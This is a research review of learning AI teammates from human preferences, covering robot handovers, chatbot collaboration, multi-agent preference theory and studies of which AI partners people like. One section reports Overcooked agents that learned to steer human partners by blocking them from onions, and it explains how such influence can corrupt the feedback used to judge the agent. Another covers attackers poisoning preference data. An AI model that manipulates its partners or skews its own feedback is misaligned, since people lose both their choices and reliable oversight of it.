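With Human Gain teammates, the weaker players did better on all four goals than the stronger players did with Wukong. Both groups greatly preferred the Human Gain agents, even though players won somewhat less often with them and were paid an extra $2 for each win. The percentages are consistent with about 150 games per group with each agent. With so few games, a drop of 4 or 5 points in win rate could easily be chance, but the larger simulated test also found a small decline.

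The ratings may overstate the difference between Human Gain and Wukong. Before playing, everyone read that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. This was true only of Human Gain, so Wukong may have disappointed people more than it otherwise would have. The players' own survey answers had also determined the training goals, so players with other priorities might like Human Gain less.

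Designers can adjust how much the agent gives up for its teammate. In one version, the agent helps the human only when it estimates that the team's prospects are above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the team wins more games but the agent does less for the human's goals. The right threshold depends on how much each player cares about winning.

### Handing over an object

When a robot hands someone a bottle, it has to match the person's movement and let go at the right time. A programmer would struggle to write a formula for a good handover, but anyone who takes the bottle can tell whether it felt right.

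In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) trained a robot arm to hand a 1.5-litre water bottle to people who approached at different speeds. Training adjusted only seven numbers, including the stiffness of the arm and how readily the fingers opened. After a handover, the person could score it from 1 to 10 or say whether it was better than another. People mostly gave scores when a handover was very good or very bad. A single statistical model learned from both kinds of feedback and estimated its own uncertainty, which is useful with so little data.

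The robot made 40 handovers before its first update and 10 more before each later one. The reward model let it evaluate many other settings without trying them on anyone. Each update multiplied the probability of a setting by an exponential function of its predicted reward, with a limit on how far the settings could move in one update. This rule is nearly the same as the solution to the KL-penalised objective used for chatbots.

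Over five separate runs, the average estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8. The robot learned to hold its arm less stiffly, so the bottle turned more easily with the person's hand. When the person was standing still, people liked handovers that took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and disliked ones that took 1 to 2 seconds. When the person was moving quickly, they preferred a softer arm but a firmer grip. Kupcsik and colleagues tested one object with a small number of people, and their method didn't model how the person would respond to the robot.

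A later system learned from both recordings of people and human judgements. For *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 handovers between people, in which the receiver was walking. To decide where to move its hand, the robot finds the recorded receivers whose paths were most like the approaching person's and averages the movements of the people who handed them the object. Human comparisons are then used to adjust the arm's stiffness and damping, how far ahead the robot aims and how hard a person must pull before it lets go. This took only 20 rounds of comparison, because the robot already had the movement from the recordings.

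In a test with eight people, participants chose the tuned settings over random ones 29 times out of 40. Random settings are a weak baseline, since a competent engineer would not use them. Participants also rated the moving handover 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.1 for a robot that waited for them to enter a fixed area. The moving handover was also faster, taking 3.2 seconds instead of 6.9. These differences show the value of adapting to the person's movement, but not how much the comparisons contributed. The system uses the same settings for everybody, although Kim, Kim and colleagues note that the best ones probably depend on a person's height and walking speed.

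### Assistants that work over several turns

A chatbot helping someone write an article is also working with a partner whose goals it doesn't fully know. Standard training scores one answer at a time, which can make the chatbot a poor collaborator. If a user asks for an article without saying who will read it, asking about the audience may lead to a better article with less rewriting, but a complete draft looks more helpful as a single answer.

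Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to reward answers for where they lead. In their method, *CollabLLM*, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible answer. The reward for an answer $m$ is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{future turns})\big]$$

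This method estimates an answer's action value instead of its immediate appeal. The score $R$ combines task success with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for how much the user had to read and write. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

With simulated users, the best versions improved task results by an average of 18.5% relative to the better of two baselines. Accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner.

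Training also worked better than telling the original model to ask questions, since people complained that the original model then kept asking the same ones. But the trained model still asked too many. In a test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%. Some users complained that they had to repeat information.

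### Realistic practice partners for chatbots

A simulated user serves the same purpose as a model of the human player in Overcooked, and it can be just as misleading. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act like a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

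In a study, 283 participants compared the assistants' answers side by side during writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no real difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%.

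Swapping the simulated users shows a likely reason. AI judges scored the conversations out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, which is cooperative and writes clear messages. They are almost 10 points apart with the user based on real messages, which leaves things out and can be ambiguous. This difference between the results with the two users is much like the gap between self-play and cross-play.

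Using a more capable model to role-play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned user model did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like one. More realistic role-play did help. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the simplest role-play beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Starting the simulated conversations with real opening messages or with instructions to take on traits such as impatience raised this rate, to as much as 61.3% with the trait instructions. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model won 68.4% of comparisons.

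These findings seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' *CollabLLM*, in which an assistant trained with a role-playing model then did better with real people. But the two projects used different assistants, rewards and ratings, and *CollabLLM* told its simulated users to copy typical human habits. Role-play can probably help, but it is a less reliable substitute for people than a model trained on what people wrote.

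The same caution applies to *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), which trained an assistant to predict how the user would reply to a draft before showing it to them. If the assistant predicts a complaint, it revises the draft first. During training, the correct prediction is the reply that a simulated user actually gives. For drafts that the assistant discarded, the program prompts the simulated user afterwards for the reply it would have given.

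Accuracy on a mathematics task rose to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary GRPO. Much of that gain came from drafting and revising, since the same system reached 77.8% without prediction training. Prediction training also reduced the number of user replies needed by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Pushing the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores on all three kinds of task. Zeng and colleagues used only a simulated user, so the assistant may have learned to predict another language model's complaints better than a person's.

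### Learning from users' own replies

Users already judge chatbots as they use them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the messages in over a million chatbot conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and gave some idea of what they wanted changed, while only 1.25% of messages were praise.

A request for a change works like a regression mark in the Playhouse, but it also indicates how to improve the answer. The team had a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback. If a reward model scored the rewrite at least as high as the original, the team used the two as a preference pair for DPO, with the rewrite preferred. During training, the team also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences from earlier conversations, so it could learn that one user likes short answers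 and another likes long ones.

The resulting models followed instructions and matched individual users' preferences better than the baselines, and a study with human judges found the same pattern. But follow-up messages are an uneven sample of users' opinions, because people who give up leave no correction and those pleased with a wrong answer have no reason to ask for a better one.

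## What preference data must cover when two agents act

Any set of comparisons leaves some behaviour out. When only one agent acts, a designer can often tolerate the gaps by restricting the agent to good behaviour that the data cover. With two agents, this may not be enough, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the data must include. They assume a fixed set of recorded games and each player's stated preferences between pairs of them. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by a lone deviation, meaning a change to their own policy while the others keep theirs.

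### Two games with identical data

Suppose two players each choose L or R, and the data contain only the pairs (L,L) and (R,R). The table gives player one's payoff first.

| Choices | In the data? | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| L, R | No | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| R, L | No | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| R, R | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In game one, player one earns 1 point more from L than from R, whatever player two does. Player two does best by matching, so only (L,L) is stable. In game two, R is always 1 point better for player one, and only (R,R) is stable. In both games, each player is indifferent between the two recorded outcomes, so their comparisons split evenly.

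If a learner has player one choose L with probability $p$, player one loses $1-p$ points in game one and $p$ points in game two. At least one of these losses is half a point or more, so no algorithm can do well in both games, however many comparisons it has. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit with a pair of games in which the players' interests are opposed.

A single agent can handle missing data by assuming that untried actions are bad. If the data cover the best policy, this assumption reduces the agent's performance only slightly. In the two games above, the same assumption makes both (L,L) and (R,R) look stable, because stability depends on what a player would gain by switching to an action that isn't in the data.

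### Covering lone deviations

The distance from an equilibrium is the Nash gap, the total that players could gain from lone deviations:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical method makes a high estimate of what each player could get by deviating and a low estimate of what they get by not deviating. It then picks the policies with the smallest estimated gap.

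Suppose payoffs in the example range from 0 to 2. If the data include only (L,L) and (R,R), either player might gain a point by leaving either outcome, so each outcome has an estimated gap of 2. Once the data include the mixed outcomes of game one, the gap is 0 for (L,L) and 1 for (R,R). Comparisons can supply this information because a gap depends only on differences between payoffs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough for preference data to cover an equilibrium and the action pairs reached when one player deviates from it, assuming that rewards and the game's dynamics are linear in known features. If each player has ten actions, that means covering 19 of the 100 possible pairs. Their procedure, however, would take too long to run in practice.

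The requirement comes from earlier work on data with recorded rewards. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that leaving a single deviation out of the data can make the equilibrium impossible to identify. In their example, player one tries to maximize a number and player two tries to minimize it. The data give 0.25 for (L,L), 0.5 for (L,R) and 0.75 for (R,R). If the missing value for (R,L) is 0, the equilibrium is (L,L), but if it is 1, the equilibrium is (R,R). Using comparisons instead of rewards doesn't solve this problem, because anyone with recorded rewards could generate comparisons from them.

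This is a worst case, and *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that covering only the deviation that looks most profitable when every uncertainty is resolved in its favour can be enough. A KL penalty towards a reference policy can also replace the deliberately cautious estimates, as *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves for games with opposed interests and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) proves for games in general. The penalty doesn't remove the need for data on deviations by a single agent.

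### Shared rewards and human partners

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the players share one score. If a designer controls both players, the difficulty in the example disappears. The best joint policy is an equilibrium, because any player who could gain by changing only their own policy would also raise the team's score. Data that cover this policy let a cautious learner treat the team as a single agent.

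When an agent works with a human partner, training controls only one of the two players. Cui and Du note that a game against a fixed strategy reduces to a single-agent problem, but people differ from one another and do unexpected things. Suppose the records show only pairs of people who both keep left in a corridor, and the agent then meets someone who keeps right. The agent needs to know that keeping left would now cause a collision and keeping right would avoid one. But if it keeps right, both players have departed from the recorded habit, so even data on every deviation by a single player would not include this case. A Nash equilibrium guarantees that no player has a reason to deviate, but it doesn't specify how to respond if one does.

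Records of play have the same coverage problem. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that a learner can visit every situation exactly as often as equilibrium players do, know the rules perfectly and still have a Nash gap of the same order as the largest possible total reward. The weakness is in situations that arise only when several players deviate. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) suggests adding records of worse play to those of experts. For a human partner, this probably means including games in which one player blunders and the other copes.

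### Experiments with simulated preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested different mixtures of data in Overcooked and three simpler tasks. They trained expert agents and saved partly trained versions as "rookies". For Overcooked, they used 960 recorded games and 9,600 pairs, and a program labeled the preferred game in each pair using the true scores. New agents then learned from these data without further play. The table also includes Reference, a task in which each of two agents must tell the other where to go. Reference scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

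| Two experts | Expert and rookie | Two rookies | Random play | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 | −29.0 |

In Overcooked, replacing a third of the expert games with games between an expert and a rookie raised the score from 35 to 222. A second learning algorithm showed a similar pattern, while a third algorithm scored close to zero with every mixture. In Reference, adding random play was enough. In Spread, where agents must cover several landmarks, the mixture made little difference. In Tag, a chasing game, the quality of play mattered more than variety.

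These results are good evidence for using varied data, but they only weakly support the theory about lone deviations. The agents shared a reward and trained together, so the problem it describes may not arise. Games with a rookie also add play of middling quality, which may help a reward model learn what separates good games from bad ones. Testing a mixture of expert pairs, rookie pairs and random play would help separate these explanations, but the team didn't do this. They also didn't test the agents with people or unfamiliar partners.

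### Smoothing rewards and penalising rare actions

Two additions made the learning more practical. The first is a smoothing penalty on the learned reward, much like the one that helped the off-road robot. It discourages the model from putting all the reward on the final step or relying on an irrelevant habit, such as opening moves that identify experts. Without smoothing, the score in Reference fell from −18.9 to −21.9, but the Overcooked score was no lower.

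The second addition is a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. The agent maximises the total of

$$\hat{r}(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_b(a \mid s)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the rescaled learned reward and $\pi_b$ is a clone of all the recorded play. This resembles a KL penalty, but it favours the most common action instead of matching how often players took each one. In Overcooked, agents scored 0 with $\beta = 0$, about 150 with $\beta = 1$ and 239 with $\beta = 10$.

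The penalty may account for much of the result. The team limited it to −10, which is ten times the standard deviation of the learned reward in size. At $\beta = 10$, any choice with a probability below 37% under the clone incurs the full penalty. The learned reward also matched the true one poorly in Overcooked. With both on the same scale, their average squared difference was 2.04 for the most varied data, about the 2 expected from unrelated signals.

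Zhang and colleagues offer the harmless explanation that a reward for cooking soup differs this much from a reward for serving it, even though both encourage the same work. An agent trained on the penalty alone would show how much the preferences contributed, but the published comparisons don't include one.

### Corrupted answers

Some answers in a real dataset will be careless or malicious. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker change a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data in any way, including the recorded games and each agent's preferences. Their method fits the rewards with a procedure designed to resist corrupted answers, then looks for policies with a small estimated Nash gap.

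If the clean data cover every relevant direction of behaviour, the guaranteed upper bound on the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$, the fraction of data that is corrupted. If they cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% therefore cuts the corruption term to about a quarter in the first case but only to a half in the second. Nobody yet knows whether a better method could improve on the square-root dependence.

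Thin coverage also makes an attack easier. If only 2% of the comparisons involve a particular deviation, an attacker who can change 1% of the data can reverse half of the evidence about it. Nika and colleagues' results are purely theoretical. Their methods for finding a Nash equilibrium are too slow to use, but they also give a faster method for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal.

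### A separate judge for each agent

Judging a whole team at once is hard when its members do different jobs. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own judge, who compares clips by how well that agent contributed. Their method, MAGPIE, fits one reward model per agent and trains the team on the sum of the models' rewards.

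Mu and colleagues prove that maximising this sum gives a Nash equilibrium, but the proof depends on demanding assumptions. A judge must prefer a change in an agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected score. A change that improves one agent's score must also not lower the others' scores by more than that agent gains. In Overcooked, a judge who watches only one cook might approve of that cook grabbing every onion, even if it leaves the other cook idle. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to understand the whole team's work, although judging agents separately was supposed to make that unnecessary.

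Adding the rewards also creates a problem of scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who answers more consistently produces larger differences in reward. The agent with the most consistent judge can therefore get the most weight in the sum, even if its job is no more important. The proof for learned rewards avoids this by assuming the same scale for every agent.

In three particle tasks and a simulated phone factory, MAGPIE performed about as well as a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. It also beat methods that used one preference for the whole team in the two tasks where Mu and colleagues compared them, but those methods were at a disadvantage because they received a random answer whenever the individual judges disagreed. The judges were hand-written rules for each role, so the tests don't show whether people can reliably judge one agent's contribution.

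### Partners who respond to the agent

Data that covers human behavior well may still miss how people change in response to an agent. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on records of people playing Overcooked together and found that the agents learned to steer their human partners.

Their method estimates the value of each action from the records and lowers its estimates for actions that the records don't contain. It can combine parts of different games. In one game, a person might pick up a plate by mistake and put it on a counter. In another, someone might notice a nearby plate, give up what they were doing and serve the soup. The method passes the value of serving back to the moment when the plate is near the person, and from there to the action of putting it down. The agent can then learn to leave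 plates near people, although nobody in the records did so on purpose. Mistakes are useful because they show how a partner reacts to something unusual.

In the first experiment, the records came from 20 ordinary games and five in which one player also had a secret task of moving ingredients to counters. Hong and colleagues then changed the rewards so that in one kitchen a soup counted double if the human delivered it, and in another a soup counted double if it was made only of tomatoes. Ten people played with the agents, with 30 games per method in each kitchen. The new agents scored higher than both clones of the recorded players and agents trained in simulation without human data. In one game, an agent put a plate beside its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup.

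A second experiment, in two different kitchens, aimed for a lasting change in the partner's strategy. Tomato soups again counted double. In the recorded games, one player knew this and the other knew only that some information was missing. The agent learned to summarise its partner's recent behaviour in a few numbers that helped predict what would happen next, and it chose its actions partly from those numbers. It learned to block the way to the onions while the person was heading for them, then return to its own work once the person turned to the tomatoes.

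This agent scored higher with people than agents that ignored the partner's past behaviour, and higher than one that received the same history but did not learn to summarise it. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, so the advantage seems to have come from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues also report much higher scores in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots.

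### Feedback from a person under influence

The agent in the second experiment had learned from a reward that counted tomato soups double, and blocking the onions helped the team score. A human teammate could have said that tomatoes were worth more. The study measured points, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the blocking or would have agreed to it. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability does harm when the agent has the wrong objective, as in recommender systems that waste people's time.

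An agent's influence on a person also makes preference data harder to interpret. Suppose a person likes making onion soup, and an agent blocks the onions until the person stops trying. Later games contain no struggle over onions, so when the person compares two of them, both may look like smooth teamwork. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score the agent as cooperative without accounting for the earlier blocking. More comparisons from the same person would not fix this, because the agent has already changed the behaviour being judged.

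To judge the agent's influence, people also need to see games in which it didn't try to influence its partner. Tencent's Human Gain method used a similar baseline, but measured players' results instead of asking for their opinions. Designers could also ask people what they want before they play, and have others who have never played with the agent compare the same recordings. If the answers differ, designers still have to decide which judgement should count. A player may have good reason to change their mind after learning that tomatoes are worth double, but perhaps not after merely giving up on onions.

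## What people prefer in an AI partner

The agent that blocked the onions raised the team's score, but a person could reasonably have disliked cooking with it. Overcooked and Hanabi give both players the same points, and many evaluations still assume that the partner who earns more of them is better. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), for example, tested a new Overcooked method with 24 people and reported only the joint score. This assumption needs checking, because the Honor of Kings players in Tencent's survey put their own MVP score ahead of winning.

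### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with AI agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. After each set of four, the person rated the agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. Six of these answers made up a teamwork rating with a maximum of 35.

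Of the eight agents, one chose legal moves at random and two followed hand-written rules. Two came from Other-Play and Any-Play, which train agents to cope with unfamiliar partners. The other three came from off-belief learning, which limits how much an agent infers from its partner's moves. None had learned from human play, because the developers of agents that had, such as piKL3, had not released them.

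Siu and colleagues also had the agents play one another, 125 games per pairing, and measured how each behaved. One measure was the entropy of an agent's actions, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of its moves that were action $a$. Entropy is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and about 3 for one that uses all 20 actions equally often. The table shows how strongly the main measures correlated with people's ratings.

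| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of action-and-reply pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

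The paper concludes that action diversity, strategic dominance and the ability to team with other AI agents predict preference better than the final score does. Strategic dominance means making plainly good moves and avoiding plainly bad ones, as in the last two rows. The findings on teaming and dominance depend heavily on the random agent, which played terribly and got the lowest ratings. Without it, the score with unrelated agents barely predicts preference, and the two dominance measures do no better than the final score. Action diversity predicts preference better than the final score only when the random agent is left out.

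Even the better predictors of ratings are weak. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.20 for 4%. In the lines fitted without the random agent, a game score 10 points higher corresponds to a rating only 2 points higher. The difference in action variety between the least and most varied agents corresponds to a rating difference of about 7 points.

That second figure comes from only seven agents, each with a single value for action variety however many people rated it. The three off-belief agents have the three highest values and were also among the best liked, so anything else that sets them apart would produce a similar correlation. People also scored higher with them than with the Other-Play and Any-Play agents, so the score looks more important in a comparison between agents than in one between individual games.

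According to the paper, a rise of one percentage point in the frequency of bad discards lowers the rating by 9 points. But apart from the random agent, no agent made bad discards in more than 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The correlation also can't show that the discards caused the low ratings.

Siu and colleagues suggest that their measures could help shape training rewards. Rewarding action variety would be risky, because the random agent's actions vary the most. The team also points out that people might want a partner in a factory to be repetitive.

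The popularity of the off-belief agents shows that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which settles a question from the group's earlier Hanabi experiment, published in 2021. People in that experiment rated an Other-Play agent poorly, although it scored very well with other agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the view at the time that people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates, even though learned agents had overtaken them in performance.

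### When a better score is enough

People usually prefer an AI partner that scores much higher than the alternatives. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people ranked three AI partners. The best-scoring partner averaged 476 points and was the first choice of 48 people. The other two averaged 370 and 356 points and were the first choice of 8 and 10 people, respectively. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which had 119 participants, the new agent scored higher than the two agents it was compared with, but people rated it significantly higher for fluency and trust than only one of them.

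The score is a weaker guide to people's preferences when an agent can help or harm its partner on purpose. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested this with 501 people in a game called Coins, where two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. In the basic version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The agents were either selfish or considerate, and either steady or so erratic that half their moves were random.

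In the last of three experiments, 301 people played one round with an agent, rated it and then chose whether to play again with it or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence together accounted for about 24% of the variation in this choice, compared with 10% for the person's score. Each extra point of warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent again. In the other two experiments, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, once warmth was taken into account.

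The comparison somewhat favours ratings, because the same person gave the rating and made the choice moments apart, so a passing mood could affect both, whereas the game calculated the score. Coins is also partly competitive, so "warm" there may largely mean "doesn't take my coins". A partner in Overcooked can still be inconsiderate, even though it can't profit at the other cook's expense.

### Choosing how a partner behaves

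Instead of working out what people like from their ratings, designers can let them adjust the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did this in Overcooked with a method called Behavior Shaping. During training, the agent's reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \sum_k \omega_k\, \psi_k$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, 1 point per soup here, and $\psi_k$ is 1 when the agent does job $k$ and 0 otherwise. The three jobs are putting an onion in a pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. The weights $\omega_k$ are drawn at random for each episode, and the agent can see them. It therefore learns to behave differently for different weights, and a person can later set them by hand. In the experiments, "encourage" meant a weight of 1, "neutral" 0 and "discourage" −1.

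The first experiment hid these controls and left every weight at zero. The 59 participants played short rounds with this agent and with an ordinary self-play agent. They scored higher with the new agent, and preferred it, in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all three adjustable jobs, so changing the weights had given the agent little variety to practise with.

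In the second experiment, 116 people played in two kitchens each and earned a bonus for every soup. Their AI partner had two settings, one for onions and one for dishing up and delivering. People played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-step scale. For the tenth round, they chose which kind of partner they wanted.

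| Difference from a partner with hidden settings, at equal score | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing a partner's settings was enough to make it feel predictable, but people enjoyed the partner significantly more only if they had chosen the settings themselves. Each extra soup was associated with a rise of 1.23 steps in enjoyment, and having control with a slightly larger rise. Whether the partner seemed to follow its settings mattered more when the person had chosen them. In every kitchen, people were most likely to choose the controllable partner for the final round.

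People often didn't choose the settings with the highest average score. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations did as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. But after three rounds with the controls, many people may not have known which combination worked best. Showing people each combination's average score before they chose would separate the two explanations.

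### Preparing for unknown tastes

An agent can also prepare for people's tastes without asking about them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup but a mixed soup earns no points. The tomatoes are further away, so agents trained to score points learn to make only onion soup. If a person starts a tomato soup, such an agent adds an onion and ruins it.

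Hidden-utility self-play trains an agent with simulated partners that have private preferences. The method starts with a list of events, such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot, and gives each a random weight. In Distant Tomato, the weight for picking up a tomato is 0, 10 or 20, and the weight for picking up an onion is −5, 0 or 5. The partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events, and may or may not include the points for soup.

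For each of 36 sets of weights, the program trains a pair of agents together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the game score. It keeps 18 of the hidden-reward agents, chosen to differ as much as possible in how often they cause each event, and adds 18 partners of different skill levels, trained to maximise the game score. The final agent practises with partners drawn at random from these 36 partners. It is rewarded only for the game score and never sees a partner's weights, so it has to work out from the partner's behaviour whether to fetch onions or tomatoes.

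The resulting agent averaged 278 points in Distant Tomato when paired with a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot. Agents from three rival methods, trained only with partners that played to score points, averaged between 16 and 23 with the scripted partner.

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games, aiming for the highest score they could get. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable when their partners were so fast that the people had little left to do. This discomfort suggests that people want more from a game than points.

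In four kitchens, people clearly preferred the new agent. In Coordination Ring, they ranked another agent higher, although some praised the new agent in their comments as the only one that made way when the two cooks got stuck. In the Many Orders kitchen, the new agent also scored highest, with 383 points compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

In Distant Tomato, people preferred the new agent, though it did not score best. From one of the two starting positions, it averaged 332 points, while the best rival averaged 351. Scores varied so much that this gap could easily be chance, but a large scoring advantage certainly doesn't explain the preference. People ranked the agents after playing freely, when they could cook tomatoes if they wanted, while the scores came from games they were trying to win. The new agent added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.4 times per game on average,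 and the others never did.

With only 12 people per kitchen, these rankings are rough. In a later study, *CooT* (2025), 36 people tried four partners in Coordination Ring, including one trained with hidden-utility self-play. Half of the people preferred CooT, an agent that adapts to its partner over repeated rounds. This result doesn't show how CooT and hidden-utility self-play compare in a kitchen where tastes in ingredients matter.

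### Guessing or asking

Hidden-utility self-play and Behavior Shaping both use a weighted sum of events. The weights in hidden-utility self-play describe a simulated partner's preferences, which the agent has to infer, while in Behavior Shaping the person sets the weights to specify how the agent should behave.

Guessing people's preferences requires no human data, and it can cover tastes that people wouldn't think to mention. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. But the proof allows any reward, while the program only puts random weights on a short list of events that the designers wrote. Random weights also don't show which tastes are common, and the proof doesn't account for people changing how they play in response to their partner.

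The final agent also accommodates a person's preferences only when doing so earns points. If a person enjoys delivering soup but is slow at it, an agent trained for the game score has an incentive to deliver the soup itself, even if it has correctly inferred what the person enjoys. If the person says that delivering matters to them, designers can value it separately from the score. Asking has limits too, since people can answer only about the options they are offered and may not know what they like until they have played for a while.

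### Judging during play, afterwards and from outside

A person who judges the agent during play can point to the exact move that bothered them. Siu and colleagues gave their Hanabi players a button to press whenever the partner's last move seemed questionable. The agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable in 43% of the presses that followed a play, and that the card was playable in 13% of those that followed a discard. Excluding the random agent, each of these mistakes made up about 1% of moves or fewer in games between agents, so people seem to notice them.

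The other presses are harder to interpret. Some may mark other real mistakes, and others may mark good moves whose point the player couldn't see. Siu and colleagues recall a famous AlphaGo move that observers first took for an error and later recognised as decisive. Training on button presses would discourage such moves. In a cooperative game this may sometimes be right, since a brilliant move can fail if it confuses the partner. The absence of a press is also ambiguous, because a busy player may forget the button.

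Someone who judges a partner after the game knows how everything turned out, but the result can bias their judgement. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports on 21 games played with an AI teammate. People who won rated their trust in it at 3.36 out of 6 on average, and the others at 2.44. With so few games, this is only suggestive, and a better teammate may both win more games and deserve more trust. People also forget what agents were like. After 12 rounds of Coins with four agents, they could describe only about 80% of the agents, whereas 94% of people who had met just one could describe it.

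An onlooker sees both players and can replay the recording, but may miss how the behaviour felt. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people a robot driving past a group of pedestrians in virtual reality. They saw the same paths from above, from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint and from the viewpoint of a pedestrian further away. The robot passed within 95 centimetres of the nearest pedestrian, and people found that pedestrian's view significantly more disturbing than the view from above. Their ratings of how friendly and likeable the robot seemed did not differ significantly between those two views, so an onlooker's judgement may be adequate for some qualities and misleading for others. The participants shared no task with the robot, so a working partner might judge differently.

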